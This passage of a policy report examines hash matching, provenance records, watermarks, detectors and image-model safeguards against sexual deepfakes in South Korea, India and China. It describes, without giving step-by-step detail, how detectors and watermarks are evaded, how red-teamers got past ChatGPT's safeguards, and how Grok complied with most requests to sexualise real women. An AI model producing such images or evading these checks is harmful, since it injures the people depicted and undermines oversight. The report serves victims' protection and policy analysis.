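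SWGfL's November 2025 list of 17 participants included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, OnlyFans and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Google was not yet on the list, though Neowin reports that it has announced a partnership. Telegram, where much of the South Korean material circulates, was not on it either.

StopNCII is reasonably accessible outside the West. It is available in more than 25 languages, according to a 2025 conference document from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. StopNCII's *Global Network of Partners* includes the South Korean Standards Commission, Taiwan's government centre for sexual images, the RATI Foundation in India and groups in Mexico and Peru. Organisations in Nigeria and Tanzania have endorsed it. In Indonesia the partners include the legal aid group LBH APIK Jakarta and SAFEnet, which also campaigns against Komdigi's removals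 of political posts. SAFEnet can do both without contradiction because the person depicted starts the StopNCII process and no ministry takes part.

These partners mostly advise and support victims, since only the person in the picture can submit it. SWGfL is testing a Global Clearing Centre that would let organisations worldwide use the system to get images removed. A body like South Korea's support centre would gain most, because its staff already hold the pictures and search for copies.

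Children have a separate service called Take It Down, which shares its name with the American takedown law but is not part of it. NCMEC, the American centre that receives reports of CSAM, runs it for anyone in the world who was under 18 in the picture. The user's device computes the hash, as in the adult service. The service is anonymous, so NCMEC can't tell users whether a platform has found a match.

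Hash matching has worked best against CSAM, for which platforms have used it longest. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the industry body Tech Coalition, credits matching with the vast majority of the CSAM that companies identify and report. That share partly reflects which material is easiest to find, since companies cannot match an image that nobody has added to a hash list.

### Why synthetic images are harder to match

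StopNCII and Take It Down suit someone who still has a private picture she took and fears that a former partner will post it. She can submit its hash before anyone uploads the picture. The victim of a fake has usually never had the file and may not know it exists. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, gives this as the reason SWGfL's British helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images that year, out of 4,390 direct contacts.

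The student in the example can take screenshots of the three fakes she has seen in the Telegram group. StopNCII accepts screenshots if she removes the borders without cropping the picture itself. She could then stop most plain copies from appearing on Instagram or Reddit. She cannot list the nine fakes on the man's laptop, though listing those would help most because nobody has spread them yet.

A child in her position has fewer options. NCMEC tells children not to download a picture to submit it, and to use the device that originally took it. The advice is sensible because downloading CSAM can be a crime, even for a friend trying to help the victim. But when a classmate made the fake, the device belongs to him. NCMEC refers children who can't access the device to its reporting line, where staff can help get a specific image taken down.

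Making another fake is also much easier than obtaining another real picture. If a former partner has five private photos, five hashes cover them, but someone with a nudification tool can make a new image from every photo a woman has ever posted, and each new image needs its own hash. In January 2026, Grok posted millions of new pictures on X in nine days. Matching could have slowed the reposting of those pictures but not their creation.

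StopNCII uses PDQ or PhotoDNA for photos but the cryptographic hash MD5 for videos, so trimming or compressing a face-swapped clip is enough to prevent a match. Its operators suggest also hashing a few screenshots of the video, which should at least match the thumbnail.

StopNCII covers only public posts on participating platforms, and its operators say that encryption prevents matching on most messaging services. In the British helpline's data, 19.6% of sharing took place in private channels. In the South Korean judgments that Cho studied, Telegram groups alone accounted for more than a third of cases.

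Encryption only partly explains the gap on Telegram, because its ordinary groups aren't end-to-end encrypted and the company could check images in them against a list of hashes. In December 2024 it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that lists CSAM, and agreed to use its hashes on public parts of the service. Telegram could therefore match fakes of adults in public channels without building anything new. Whether it should also check private groups is a question of users' privacy.

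StopNCII's definition of an intimate image also excludes some pictures that would do serious harm in Indonesia or Malaysia. Mortimer counted 39 reports in 2025 of "culturally sensitive" images that did not meet the British legal standard, such as a picture of a woman without the hijab she normally wears. A fake that removes only a headscarf would not qualify for StopNCII either.

Platforms could solve the missing-file problem themselves. When a victim reports a fake to Instagram, Meta has the file even if she doesn't, and it can compute the hash when it deletes the picture. In November 2025, Meta said it would soon start using StopNCII to give other companies hashes of the intimate images it removes. One successful complaint would then protect her on several networks. India could get the same benefit with little extra work, because its platforms must already keep a copy of what they remove.

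### South Korea's upload filter

Since 10 December 2021, South Korea has required larger platforms to check uploads against a state database. The requirement comes from a 2020 amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act, which parliament passed after the Nth Room case, in which men used Telegram rooms to sell sexual footage of women and girls they had blackmailed. It applies to file-sharing services, and to social networks, forums and search engines with at least 1 billion won (about $720,000) in annual sales or 100,000 daily users.

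The Standards Commission supplies the database, adding a digital fingerprint of each item it decides is illegal sexual footage, a false video or CSAM. Platforms compare uploads with these fingerprints and block any uploads that match. They must also restrict searches for such material and warn users that posting it is a crime.

The duty was controversial from its first week. Users of the messaging app KakaoTalk posted screenshots of the app checking their cat videos, and Yoon Suk Yeol, then a presidential candidate, asked how a country that inspected such videos could be free. Matching software has to examine every file, but it does this by computing a code and comparing it with the codes of known files, without anyone watching the video. South Korean companies objected, with better reason, that they had to build the filter while Telegram, whose chat rooms had prompted the law, did not.

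KakaoTalk applied the check only to its open group chats, which strangers can join, and at first only to videos, animated images and compressed files. Such a filter would miss still pictures like the student's three fakes, even if the Commission had already ruled on them. It would also miss anything in a private group.

The database can be no more current than the Commission's decisions. During the half-year gap in its work on sexual images, the Commission presumably added very little to the database, so a new fake could have spread on South Korean platforms without triggering the filter. StopNCII avoids this delay because platforms can receive a hash without anyone approving it first.

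The filter's effect is hard to measure. The regulator publishes annual reports from the platforms, but the headline totals count complaints and deletions, not uploads the filter blocked. The support centre's deletion requests kept rising after the filter began, but this doesn't prove the filter failed, because the centre also took on more victims and about half of its requests now concern illegal sites, whose operators have no reason to run a filter. The filter probably keeps known videos off mainstream South Korean services, but this conclusion rests mostly on expectation rather than direct evidence.

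### India's two planned databases

India's Supreme Court has ordered a database for images of children, and the government has proposed one that would also cover adults. The order arises from the court's September 2024 ruling that a platform loses its safe harbour unless it removes child abuse material and immediately reports it to the police. In August 2026 the judges expressed concern that platforms were not complying. IANS's *Take child sexual abuse material circulation on social media seriously* (2026) reports that the Just Rights for Children Alliance had asked for criminal action against platforms that failed to report such material.

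In the resulting order of 15 October, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), Justices J.B. Pardiwala and K. Vinod Chandran of the Supreme Court of India directed the central government to create a national database for removing this material across platforms, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Directs Union To Create National Database On Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) reported. The database would list hashes and web addresses.

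The addresses matter because Indian sellers have adapted to the law. The court's 2024 judgment cited a news report that they sold links to child abuse material on social media for between 40 and 5,000 rupees, without sending any file. A platform has no picture to hash in these sales, but it can recognise a listed link. Platforms still need hashes because an address goes out of date as soon as the seller moves the material, while a hash still works.

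The order includes safeguards for the database. It distinguishes between material of known and unknown origin, presumably because officials can notify an uploader only if they know who it is, and it covers proper notice and a complaints procedure. It also calls for dedicated grievance officers and a standard reporting form for platforms, and it considers fines and the confiscation of profits from paywalled material. The judges also held that internet access is a fundamental right and rejected blanket restrictions on children, according to *Supreme Court calls internet access a fundamental right for children* (Fathima and Chandrashekar, 2026).

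The court sees a role for Sahyog, the home ministry's portal for sending takedown notices. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) quotes the judges as expecting "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing". The next hearing is tentatively set for 10 December 2026.

Images of adults came up on 27 October, twelve days after the order, when Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told a different bench, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, that the government was close to a policy on both CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated nudes. *Centre mulls policy to tackle child pornography, deepfake nudes* (Mohanty, 2026) lists the policy's main parts as a national hash database, a central portal where victims could report anonymously, AI monitoring, and deadlines for reporting to the police. The IT ministry would amend the IT Rules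 to make detection tools compulsory for companies such as Meta, Google, X and Telegram.

The bench called the existing mechanism inadequate. It gave the government four weeks to file an affidavit setting out its steps and a timetable, but set the next hearing for 17 November, a week before those four weeks ended. The hearing does not seem to have produced a published policy. Until one appears, an Indian woman can use StopNCII and the two-hour complaint, but a platform outside StopNCII has no specific duty to look for other copies of her picture after deleting one.

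### Who decides what goes on a list

Trained analysts can decide whether an image belongs on a CSAM list by looking at the image itself, because child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever posts it. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its list this way in 2025.

Nobody can tell from a picture of an adult whether she consented to it. A hash list for images of adults therefore has to rely on somebody's word, and a false submission could block sexual pictures that a woman sells of herself. StopNCII leaves the decision to the platform, whose reviewer can see that a picture is sexual but not who submitted it. Sites such as OnlyFans, which requires the consent of everyone shown, should be able to check their records. Instagram has no such records, but it bans nudity in most cases, so a false submission does less damage there.

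India's proposed anonymous portal could make this harder, depending on what "anonymous" means. If a state-funded centre confirmed the victim's identity but hid it from platforms and the public, the list would be based on verified complaints. If nobody knew who she was, officials could not distinguish her from an impostor or ask her about a disputed match. StopNCII does let an anonymous person withdraw her case using a case number and PIN, but SWGfL can't recover a lost PIN, and companies reserve the right to keep blocking the picture after she withdraws.

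Hash lists are also harder to scrutinise than removal orders. The poster, a journalist or a judge can look up the web address in an order, but a hash is a string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the picture. If officials added the hash of a protest photograph to a compulsory list, platforms that deleted matches automatically would remove the photograph everywhere, and their staff might never learn what it showed. This is a particular concern if India runs its list through Sahyog, because agencies already use that portal for notices under any law.

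As with fast removal, the power to list images should belong to a body that does not censor other speech. Independent auditors should also compare a sample of the hashes with the original pictures. For CSAM, the auditors could work inside an organisation that may lawfully hold the material. For images of adults, a leak from a central archive would do great harm, so auditors should instead examine the uploads that platforms block. Platforms should notify each blocked user and offer a way to object. They should also publish how often objections succeed, which would provide the missing figures on false matches.

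A leak of the hashes themselves is a smaller risk, but still a risk. NCMEC assures children that nobody can recreate an image from its hash, but in 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network to produce blurry thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes, some of them recognisable. PDQ hashes are much shorter and so contain less to recover, but lists of either kind should still go only to companies that need them.

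Britain has made hash matching a legal duty for intimate images of adults. According to Mortimer, its Crime and Policing Act of 2026 requires platforms to hash these images and share the hashes, and creates a register of confirmed images. SWGfL had campaigned for the register because some overseas sites refuse to delete such images, and Britain could block access to CSAM on those sites but not to intimate images of adults. South Korea can block such sites, but its hash database depends on the Commission's rulings.

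Because India is starting late, it can choose a system compatible with those already in use. Software cannot compare a PDQ hash with a PhotoDNA hash, or either with South Korea's own fingerprints, so a national database with its own format could not be matched against the two million images already on StopNCII. If India adopted PDQ and accepted hashes from abroad, a woman in Delhi would need to submit her picture only once.

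## Labels, provenance records and detectors

A hash list can identify only images that somebody has already found and submitted. Platforms and police forces can use provenance records, watermarks and detectors to try to recognise synthetic images that nobody has reported yet. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that names the tool used to make or edit it. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in the picture, and a detector is a program that estimates from the picture whether software generated it. India, China and South Korea have each made some of these measures compulsory since September 2025.

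### Signed records

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Suppose someone uses a compatible photo editor to add a generated background to a picture. The editor writes a record of the software, the changes, whether they involved generative AI, and any files the user started from, which the standard calls ingredients. It computes a cryptographic hash of the finished picture, adds it to the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with compatible software can later recompute the hash and check the signature against a list of trusted signers.

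A valid record proves that a particular company's software signed this file and that nobody has changed the picture since, but not that the events in the picture happened. It normally doesn't name the person who used the software. The record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so it disappears when a program saves the picture without copying the record, or when someone takes a screenshot. A missing record is therefore no evidence either way, as 박 (2026) points out in *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야*.

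### Hidden watermarks

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks images by changing their pixels. It uses two neural networks trained together. One makes small changes across the whole picture, too faint for people to notice, and the other detects them. During training, the developers distorted marked pictures so that the second network would still detect the changes after ordinary cropping or compression. A screenshot loses the image's C2PA record but will often keep its SynthID mark.

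A SynthID match is strong evidence that software from Google or one of its partners processed the picture. It doesn't show how much the software changed, so a real photo that someone retouched with a supported tool can carry the same mark as a fully generated image. Google opened its SynthID checking tool to users worldwide on 7 October 2026, and it says it has marked more than 180 billion images and videos. But pictures from other companies' models may not carry the mark, and 박 reports that independent testers removed it with certain combinations of cropping and compression.

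Neither method helps with most of the images this report has described. The operator of a nudification tool has no reason to mark its output, and someone who pastes a face onto a body in Photoshop may not use AI at all.

### Detectors

A detector works without cooperation from the company that made the image generator. Its developers train a neural network on many genuine and synthetic pictures until it learns differences between them, such as unusual noise, blurred joins or inconsistent light. The network then gives each new picture a score, and the user decides how high the score must be to call the picture synthetic. The score is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how closely the new picture resembles the training examples.

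In June 2026, Irish researchers published a review of 50 detection methods across ten datasets in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. According to 박, they put the loss of performance on unfamiliar data at 10–15% in one place and 15–20% in their conclusion. They also examined attacks in which someone who knows a detector's structure and parameters alters a fake to evade it. These attacks succeeded 81% to 96% of the time against detectors without a defence. A student sharing fakes with friends is unlikely to go to this trouble, but a commercial nudification service might.

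Detectors' scores can fall further on material from real websites. Deepfake-Eval-2024, published by American researchers in 2025, collects fakes that circulated in 2024 on 88 websites in 52 languages. On the standard performance measure, openly available detectors scored 45% lower on its images and 50% lower on its videos than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

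Face-swap benchmarks also do not cover a problem with nudified photos. The victim's face is real, so a detector that looks for manipulation in the face will examine a genuine part of the picture.

The clearest evidence that language affects detectors comes from speech. Han Jong-ki, a professor at Sejong University in Seoul, told 박 that detection accuracy fell to between 35% and 53% on noisy Korean recordings. One method, which used a speech recogniser trained only in English, classed 93% of genuine voices as fake. Han wants a Korean dataset of synthetic speech. His results concern voices rather than faces, but they show that a detector can score well in English and be nearly useless in another language.

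Watermarks can also mislead detectors. 박 describes an experiment in which researchers trained a speech detector on data where only the synthetic voices had watermarks. The detector learned to rely on the watermark, so it missed fakes without one and flagged genuine voices with one. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often, rose from 16% to 75%. Training on watermarked recordings of both genuine and synthetic voices reduced the problem. Developers of image detectors should probably take the same precaution as watermarks become common in synthetic images.

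### What India, China and South Korea require

The definition of synthetic material in India's amended IT Rules covers only audio and visual content. It excludes routine editing (such as colour correction), good-faith work on documents, and changes that only improve accessibility. The Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates explains that the rules separate prohibited from permitted content. Non-consensual intimate imagery is prohibited, and services must use reasonable technical measures to stop users making or sharing it. Only permitted content must be labelled, so adding a label does not make a non-consensual fake nude lawful.

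Services must also embed lasting metadata with an identifier in permitted content, "to the extent technically feasible". A screenshot does not preserve this metadata, so NDTV's description of it as an "unerasable mark" is too optimistic. The identifier points to the intermediary's computer resource, so it can help police find the service that made a picture. The rules do not explicitly require it on prohibited images, which police most need to trace, but a general image service would probably put it on everything it produces, including any fake nude that got past its safeguards.

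Large platforms in India must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, verify the answer before publication and label the material they confirm is synthetic. In April 2026 the government proposed requiring "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout the content, according to Deccan Chronicle. ThePrint described this as a late addition to a wider package of amendments. In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring a different proposal into force separately, which suggests that the label change was still pending.

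China's rules are more detailed about what platforms should do when the evidence is incomplete. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), translated into English in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets three levels of warning. If a file's metadata shows that AI generated it, the platform must label it as synthetic. If only the uploader says so, the label must warn that it might be. If the platform has neither but finds traces of generation, the label must describe the content as suspected synthetic. This is a sensible way to use a fallible detector because the warning is no stronger than the evidence.

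Chinese providers must put their name or code and a reference number in the metadata. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets out the labelling method. If a user asks for a copy without a visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's duties, but must keep logs for at least six months. The exemption covers only the visible label, so the metadata should remain.

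South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. For ordinary AI images, a company can use a hidden mark if it tells the user at least once. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, deepfake images and videos that leave the service must carry a mark that people can perceive, and videos must show it throughout. Artistic works may display the notice less intrusively. The act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect South Korean users, which matters because many of the tools are foreign.

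But the act regulates only companies that develop AI or offer AI services. Shin & Kim classify a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user, who has no duty to label them. Someone who makes sexual composites to order with another company's tool might be exempt for the same reason, although the sexual crimes act still applies.

| | India | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 20 February 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
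| Who has duties | Services that help users make or share synthetic media | AI services, platforms and users | AI companies only |
| Visible label | Prominent, with no fixed size | Conspicuous, but optional on request | Required for deepfakes, with looser rules for art |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and identifier where feasible | Metadata; watermarks encouraged | Optional for ordinary AI output; insufficient for deepfakes |
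| Stripping marks | Platforms must not enable it | Nobody may do it maliciously or supply tools for it | No penalty for people outside AI companies |
| Penalty | Possible loss of safe harbour | Depends on other laws | Fine of up to 30 million won |

South Korea does not yet impose its fines of up to about $20,000. TRT World reported that the government planned a one-year grace period, so companies would face no penalty before 2027.

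### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

In October 2025, the American newsletter Indicator published about 500 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. The same month, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with Sora to eight social apps, and only one gave viewers any indication that it was not real.

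The journalists who ran the tests had no reason to hide where their material came from. An offender who wants a fake to pass as genuine would probably alter the file more than a normal upload does. Both tests predate the Indian and South Korean duties, so they cannot show whether the new laws have helped.

Comparable tests of Telegram or KakaoTalk, of posts in Korean, Hindi or Indonesian, or of African and Latin American platforms and languages are hard to find. A regulator could produce this evidence cheaply by uploading marked pictures of clothed, consenting adults from accounts in its own country and publishing how many the platforms labelled.

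In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, expects the metadata India requires to work poorly across platforms. The rules do not require a common standard such as C2PA, so each company can design its own format, which other platforms may be unable to read. They forbid tampering with the metadata but do not require a cryptographic signature, without which nobody can check whether it has been altered. India could fix both problems by requiring an open, signed standard without naming a particular product, as California's law does.

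### Detectors in police and government use

In March 2024 South Korean police announced a detection program trained on about 5.2 million items from some 5,400 people, mostly Koreans. They said it was about 80% accurate and planned to use the results to guide investigations, not as direct evidence.

On 10 March 2026 the interior ministry demonstrated a newer model, developed with the National Forensic Service, that examines a video as a whole and also looks for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as the face. Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, reported an accuracy of about 92% in the ministry's own validation. A headline in a press digest by KIDI (2026), a Korean insurance institute, gives 97% for what appears to be the same model, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The ministry built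 this model for elections, after authorities found 10,510 illegal AI-made election items during the 2025 presidential campaign, compared with 388 in the 2024 general election.

In June, three government bodies agreed to use the model on sexual deepfakes too, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes*. The model will check reported material first, and the agencies will pass the results on for deletion, blocking and victim support. The gender equality ministry will use it alongside commercial detectors.

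The 92% figure is not enough to predict how well the detector will work. The published accounts do not break it down by type of fake or compression, or report false alarms separately, and a model validated for election videos may do worse on nudified photos. As with hash matching, the results depend just as much on the share of fakes among the pictures checked. The table is based on the generous assumption that the model is right 92% of the time on both fakes and genuine pictures.

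| Pictures checked | Fakes among them | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports from victims | 800 | 736 | 16 |
| 1 million uploads to a social network | 100 | 92 | About 80,000 |

For the victims' reports, a positive result is nearly always right. A negative result is much less reliable, because the model would classify 248 pictures as genuine and 64 of them, about a quarter, would be fakes. Officials should therefore never refuse help because of a negative result. A real intimate picture shared without consent is also illegal and also needs deleting.

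The same model would be almost useless on its own for the uploads, which is a serious difficulty for India's requirement that large platforms verify what uploaders declare. Nishith Desai Associates expects cautious companies to label too much, which may lead users to ignore labels. WITNESS worries that platforms will mark or remove genuine footage of abuses, and objects that the rules give users no way to challenge a mistake. India has approved 13 deepfake detection projects, including Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026). Public accuracy figures for Indian or Southeast Asian faces would be more useful to platforms than a count of projects.

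### A labelled fake still does harm

A label can correct a false belief, such as a voter's belief that a candidate made a speech she never made, but a sexual fake may not cause one. Members of a Telegram group devoted to composites of classmates know the images are fake, and many joined for that reason. Grok's images in January 2026 appeared in replies from Grok's own account, so anyone who saw them knew that an AI had made them. The images still harmed the women, whose photos other people had publicly altered to undress them without their consent.

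Labels can help the offender where a law depends on what viewers are led to believe, as with defamation in Japan and Indonesia's offence of altering electronic information. South Korea's Article 14-2 does not depend on what viewers are led to believe. The South Korean government has taken a similar line on elections. Before the June 2026 local elections, a headline in The Asia Business Daily (2026) described AI fakes as illegal whether or not they were labelled.

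The objection has limits, though, because some of the harm, such as blame from relatives, comes from people believing the image is real. In Indonesia, police could treat a woman in genuine footage as a suspect, so reliable proof that a video is fake could protect the woman it depicts from prosecution. A label that stayed on the picture would help victims somewhat, but it would not give them back any control over the use of their faces.

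### Tracing, evidence and upload checks

The strongest remaining use of labels and provenance records is tracing the tool that made an image. When Telegram does not tell police who posted a fake, a surviving record or identifier can lead them to the company that runs the tool, which may hold the account, payment details and original upload of the person who made the fake. China's reference numbers and six-month logs suit this purpose, although the logs may have been deleted if a victim discovers the images a year later.

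Tracing requires the original file, because a victim's screenshot usually lacks the file's metadata. In South Korea, a victim could ask the police or the support centre to save the file, because the law against possession has no written exception for victims.

WITNESS objects that India's rules do not stop the government from making companies link identifiers to user accounts, which could expose a journalist as easily as an abuser. The rules also let platforms disclose an offender's identity to a person who claims to be his victim. A woman might need his name to sue him, but someone could also file a false complaint to unmask a critic. WITNESS recommends requiring a court order for disclosure, which would protect both women and critics but cause some delay.

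A detector can indicate that a picture is synthetic, but police still need account records, links or traces on a device to show who made it. 박 reports that South Korean police have 52 AI analysts in regional forces and are developing ways to identify which program made an image and to recover the program's history and the commands typed into it. Between 2026 and 2029, the police plan to spend 10 billion won, about $7 million, on forensic tools for AI models that people run on their own computers. This is probably a better investment for sexual deepfake cases than slightly more accurate detectors, since a victim can usually tell the police that the image is fake.

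Proof of fabrication matters more when the defence disputes it or when nobody has identified the victim. Even then it may not help the prosecution. In the Goyang case that Jung describes, a detector's finding that the pictures were synthetic would have supported the defence's claim that the women did not exist. A C2PA record that listed an uploaded photograph as an ingredient could be more useful to prosecutors, who would then know that the maker had started from an existing picture and could look for the person in it.

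Platforms could also check for marks at upload and hold an image for human review before publication if it carries a trusted AI mark and software classes it as sexual. The mark reduces the number of images to review, and the reviewer can ask the uploader for evidence that the person shown consented. WITNESS opposes automatic filtering of intimate images until there are accepted rules on consent, bias and database security, since software cannot tell whether anyone consented. Human review meets part of that objection, but it would delay some lawful erotic art.

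Such a check would mostly catch pictures from mainstream services that mark their output but fail to block a request. Speakers at a forum covered by 김 (2026), in *AI 시대 디지털 신뢰 회복하려면…"기술·제도·시민 참여 연결 필수*, wanted South Korea to develop provenance technology alongside detection and to connect its scattered support services for victims. Connecting those services would also help women depicted in images from tools that add no marks.

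## Technical safeguards in image models

Labels and detectors work on existing pictures, but the developer of an image model can act earlier by controlling what the model learns, which requests it accepts and which pictures reach the user. How well these controls work depends on how the model is released. The operator of a closed service such as ChatGPT runs the model on its own servers and can see every request. The developer of an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux publishes the parameters and cannot see what people do with their copies. Operators of nudification tools typically build them on open-weight models, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors online abuse.

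### What the model learns

A model learns to draw naked bodies mainly from pictures of naked bodies. Besides the intimate pictures mentioned earlier, researchers have found pornography and some CSAM in the large public image collections that developers train on. DeepNude, a 2019 app, worked only on women because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

Developers can filter explicit images out of the training data. OpenAI does this with image-classification software, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI does not separately report how well the filter works. Filtering also removes some art and anatomical images from the training data. When Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter within weeks.

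Developers can also retrain a finished model to stop producing nudity, which researchers call unlearning. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) tested one method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, using 4,703 written requests meant to provoke inappropriate pictures. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found 646 in the original model's pictures and 15 after retraining. Other recent methods left between 18 and 23, so the best methods perform about equally well.

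*SafeDiffusion-R1* acknowledges that strict suppression may also spoil lawful pictures of related subjects. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured this trade-off on faster models and found that settings that removed more nudity also changed ordinary pictures more. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and deletes only the forbidden part of the request. This probably works better for someone who wanted a beach scene but worded the request carelessly.

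All these tests used text prompts, but abusers usually start from an uploaded photo of the victim. The tests also counted exposed body parts, so a fake of a real woman in a bikini, like many of Grok's images in January 2026, would pass as safe. A low NudeNet score is therefore good evidence that a model avoids nudity but weak evidence that it protects real people.

### Checking requests, photos and finished pictures

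ChatGPT's image tool has checks before and after generation. A language model reads each request and can refuse it before generation starts. A monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded photo together, which matters because the user's intent can't be judged from an ordinary holiday photo alone. If generation goes ahead, the monitor examines the finished picture and can withhold it.

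OpenAI tested the whole system with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives the results for sexual content.

| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 requests, of which the three models would have let through four, two and one. OpenAI reports that the differences in forbidden pictures shown are not statistically significant. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, so the table does not establish a fourfold improvement. The requests were deliberately hard, and ordinary users would meet failures much less often. But the sexual category does not separate fakes of real people from other sexual pictures,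 so the failure rate for those fakes, which matters most here, is unknown. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, with its own system card.

Outside testers have had more success against these systems. In June 2026, testers at the security company Mindgard got sexualised and violent images from ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved to block such images, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it could get past the safeguards of every AI system it tested.

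These failures are small compared with the differences between companies. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced its January restrictions. They asked for sexualised pictures of real people and sometimes added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first batch, according to TechStory, including 17 where the reporter had said the picture would be used to degrade someone. In a second batch, it produced 29 sexualised images from 43 requests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time. The reporters did not ask for nudity, so the test covers the milder images that nudity detectors miss. The test is the best available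 evidence that a closed service can refuse this kind of edit if its owner wants it to.

### What refusing costs other users

A photo does not show whether the person in it consented, so the safe rule for a closed service is to refuse all sexual edits of real people. This rule also turns away adults who want such edits of themselves. In fewer than 4% of the confirmed Grok cases collected by Fontana and colleagues, the requester claimed to be the person pictured. Some of those claims may have been false, so the rule would have denied few people an edit they were entitled to.

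Some services block nudification only when they recognise the person in the photo. That would leave out most victims, since *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 55.78% of the people targeted in nudified images on 4chan were not celebrities. An unknown student needs the same protection as a film star, and a service can provide it without identifying her.

Output checks affect more people because they also catch pictures that nobody meant to be sexual. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API repeatedly blocks requests as sexual when ChatGPT accepts them. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, and OpenAI's system card gives no rate of wrongful refusals. Without that rate, a company's reported success does not show how much lawful art it blocks.

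### Logs, accounts and victims' reports

Logs help police trace a fake and let a service spot someone who makes repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that it monitors image requests both as they arrive and afterwards, but the card does not include the number of accounts closed for sexual fakes. Logging also means that the company stores private photos, including those of victims, and the longer it keeps them, the more a leak would expose.

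Closing accounts removes many images when few people make them, as with Grok's nine heaviest users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted more than 34,000 models of real people on the hosting site Civitai, 975 of them uploaded by one user. However, almost half of the site's uploaders had shared only one model. A limit on heavy users would not stop a student who makes twelve fakes of one classmate.

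Developers could also act on victims' reports. A closed service that receives a fake could look up who made it, close the account and refuse further edits of the same photo. Fontana and colleagues summarise a 2026 study that found reporting procedures on social networks opaque, hostile and ineffective. I know of no comparable study of the companies that make image models. A reporting system for image models would carry the same risk of false complaints as removal from platforms.

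### What survives when anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model can filter nudity out of the training data, but after release anyone can train the model further on new pictures, which can restore what the developer removed. The programs that check requests and finished pictures are separate from the model, so a person running it at home does not have to use them, and the developer receives no log of that use.

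| Safeguard | Closed service | Open-weight model | Nudification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, unlearning | Lasts, because only the company can change the model | Lasts until somebody trains it further | The operator has chosen a model that makes nudes |
| Refusals and output checks | Apply to every request | Optional for the user | Would defeat the product |
| Logs and account limits | The company holds the records | None on a private computer | The operator may hold records but has reason to hide them |
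| Victims' reports | The company can act on the account | A hosting site can delete a model, but not downloaded copies | Depends on the operator, or on companies that serve it |

Most of the further training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small, shareable file to an existing model instead of changing the whole model. By December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. For ethical reasons they did not generate any pictures, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. In a closer check of about 2,000 models of identifiable people, 96% depicted women. The 100 most downloaded included models of Hollywood actresses and the Chinese-American film star Liu Yifei, but another subject had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

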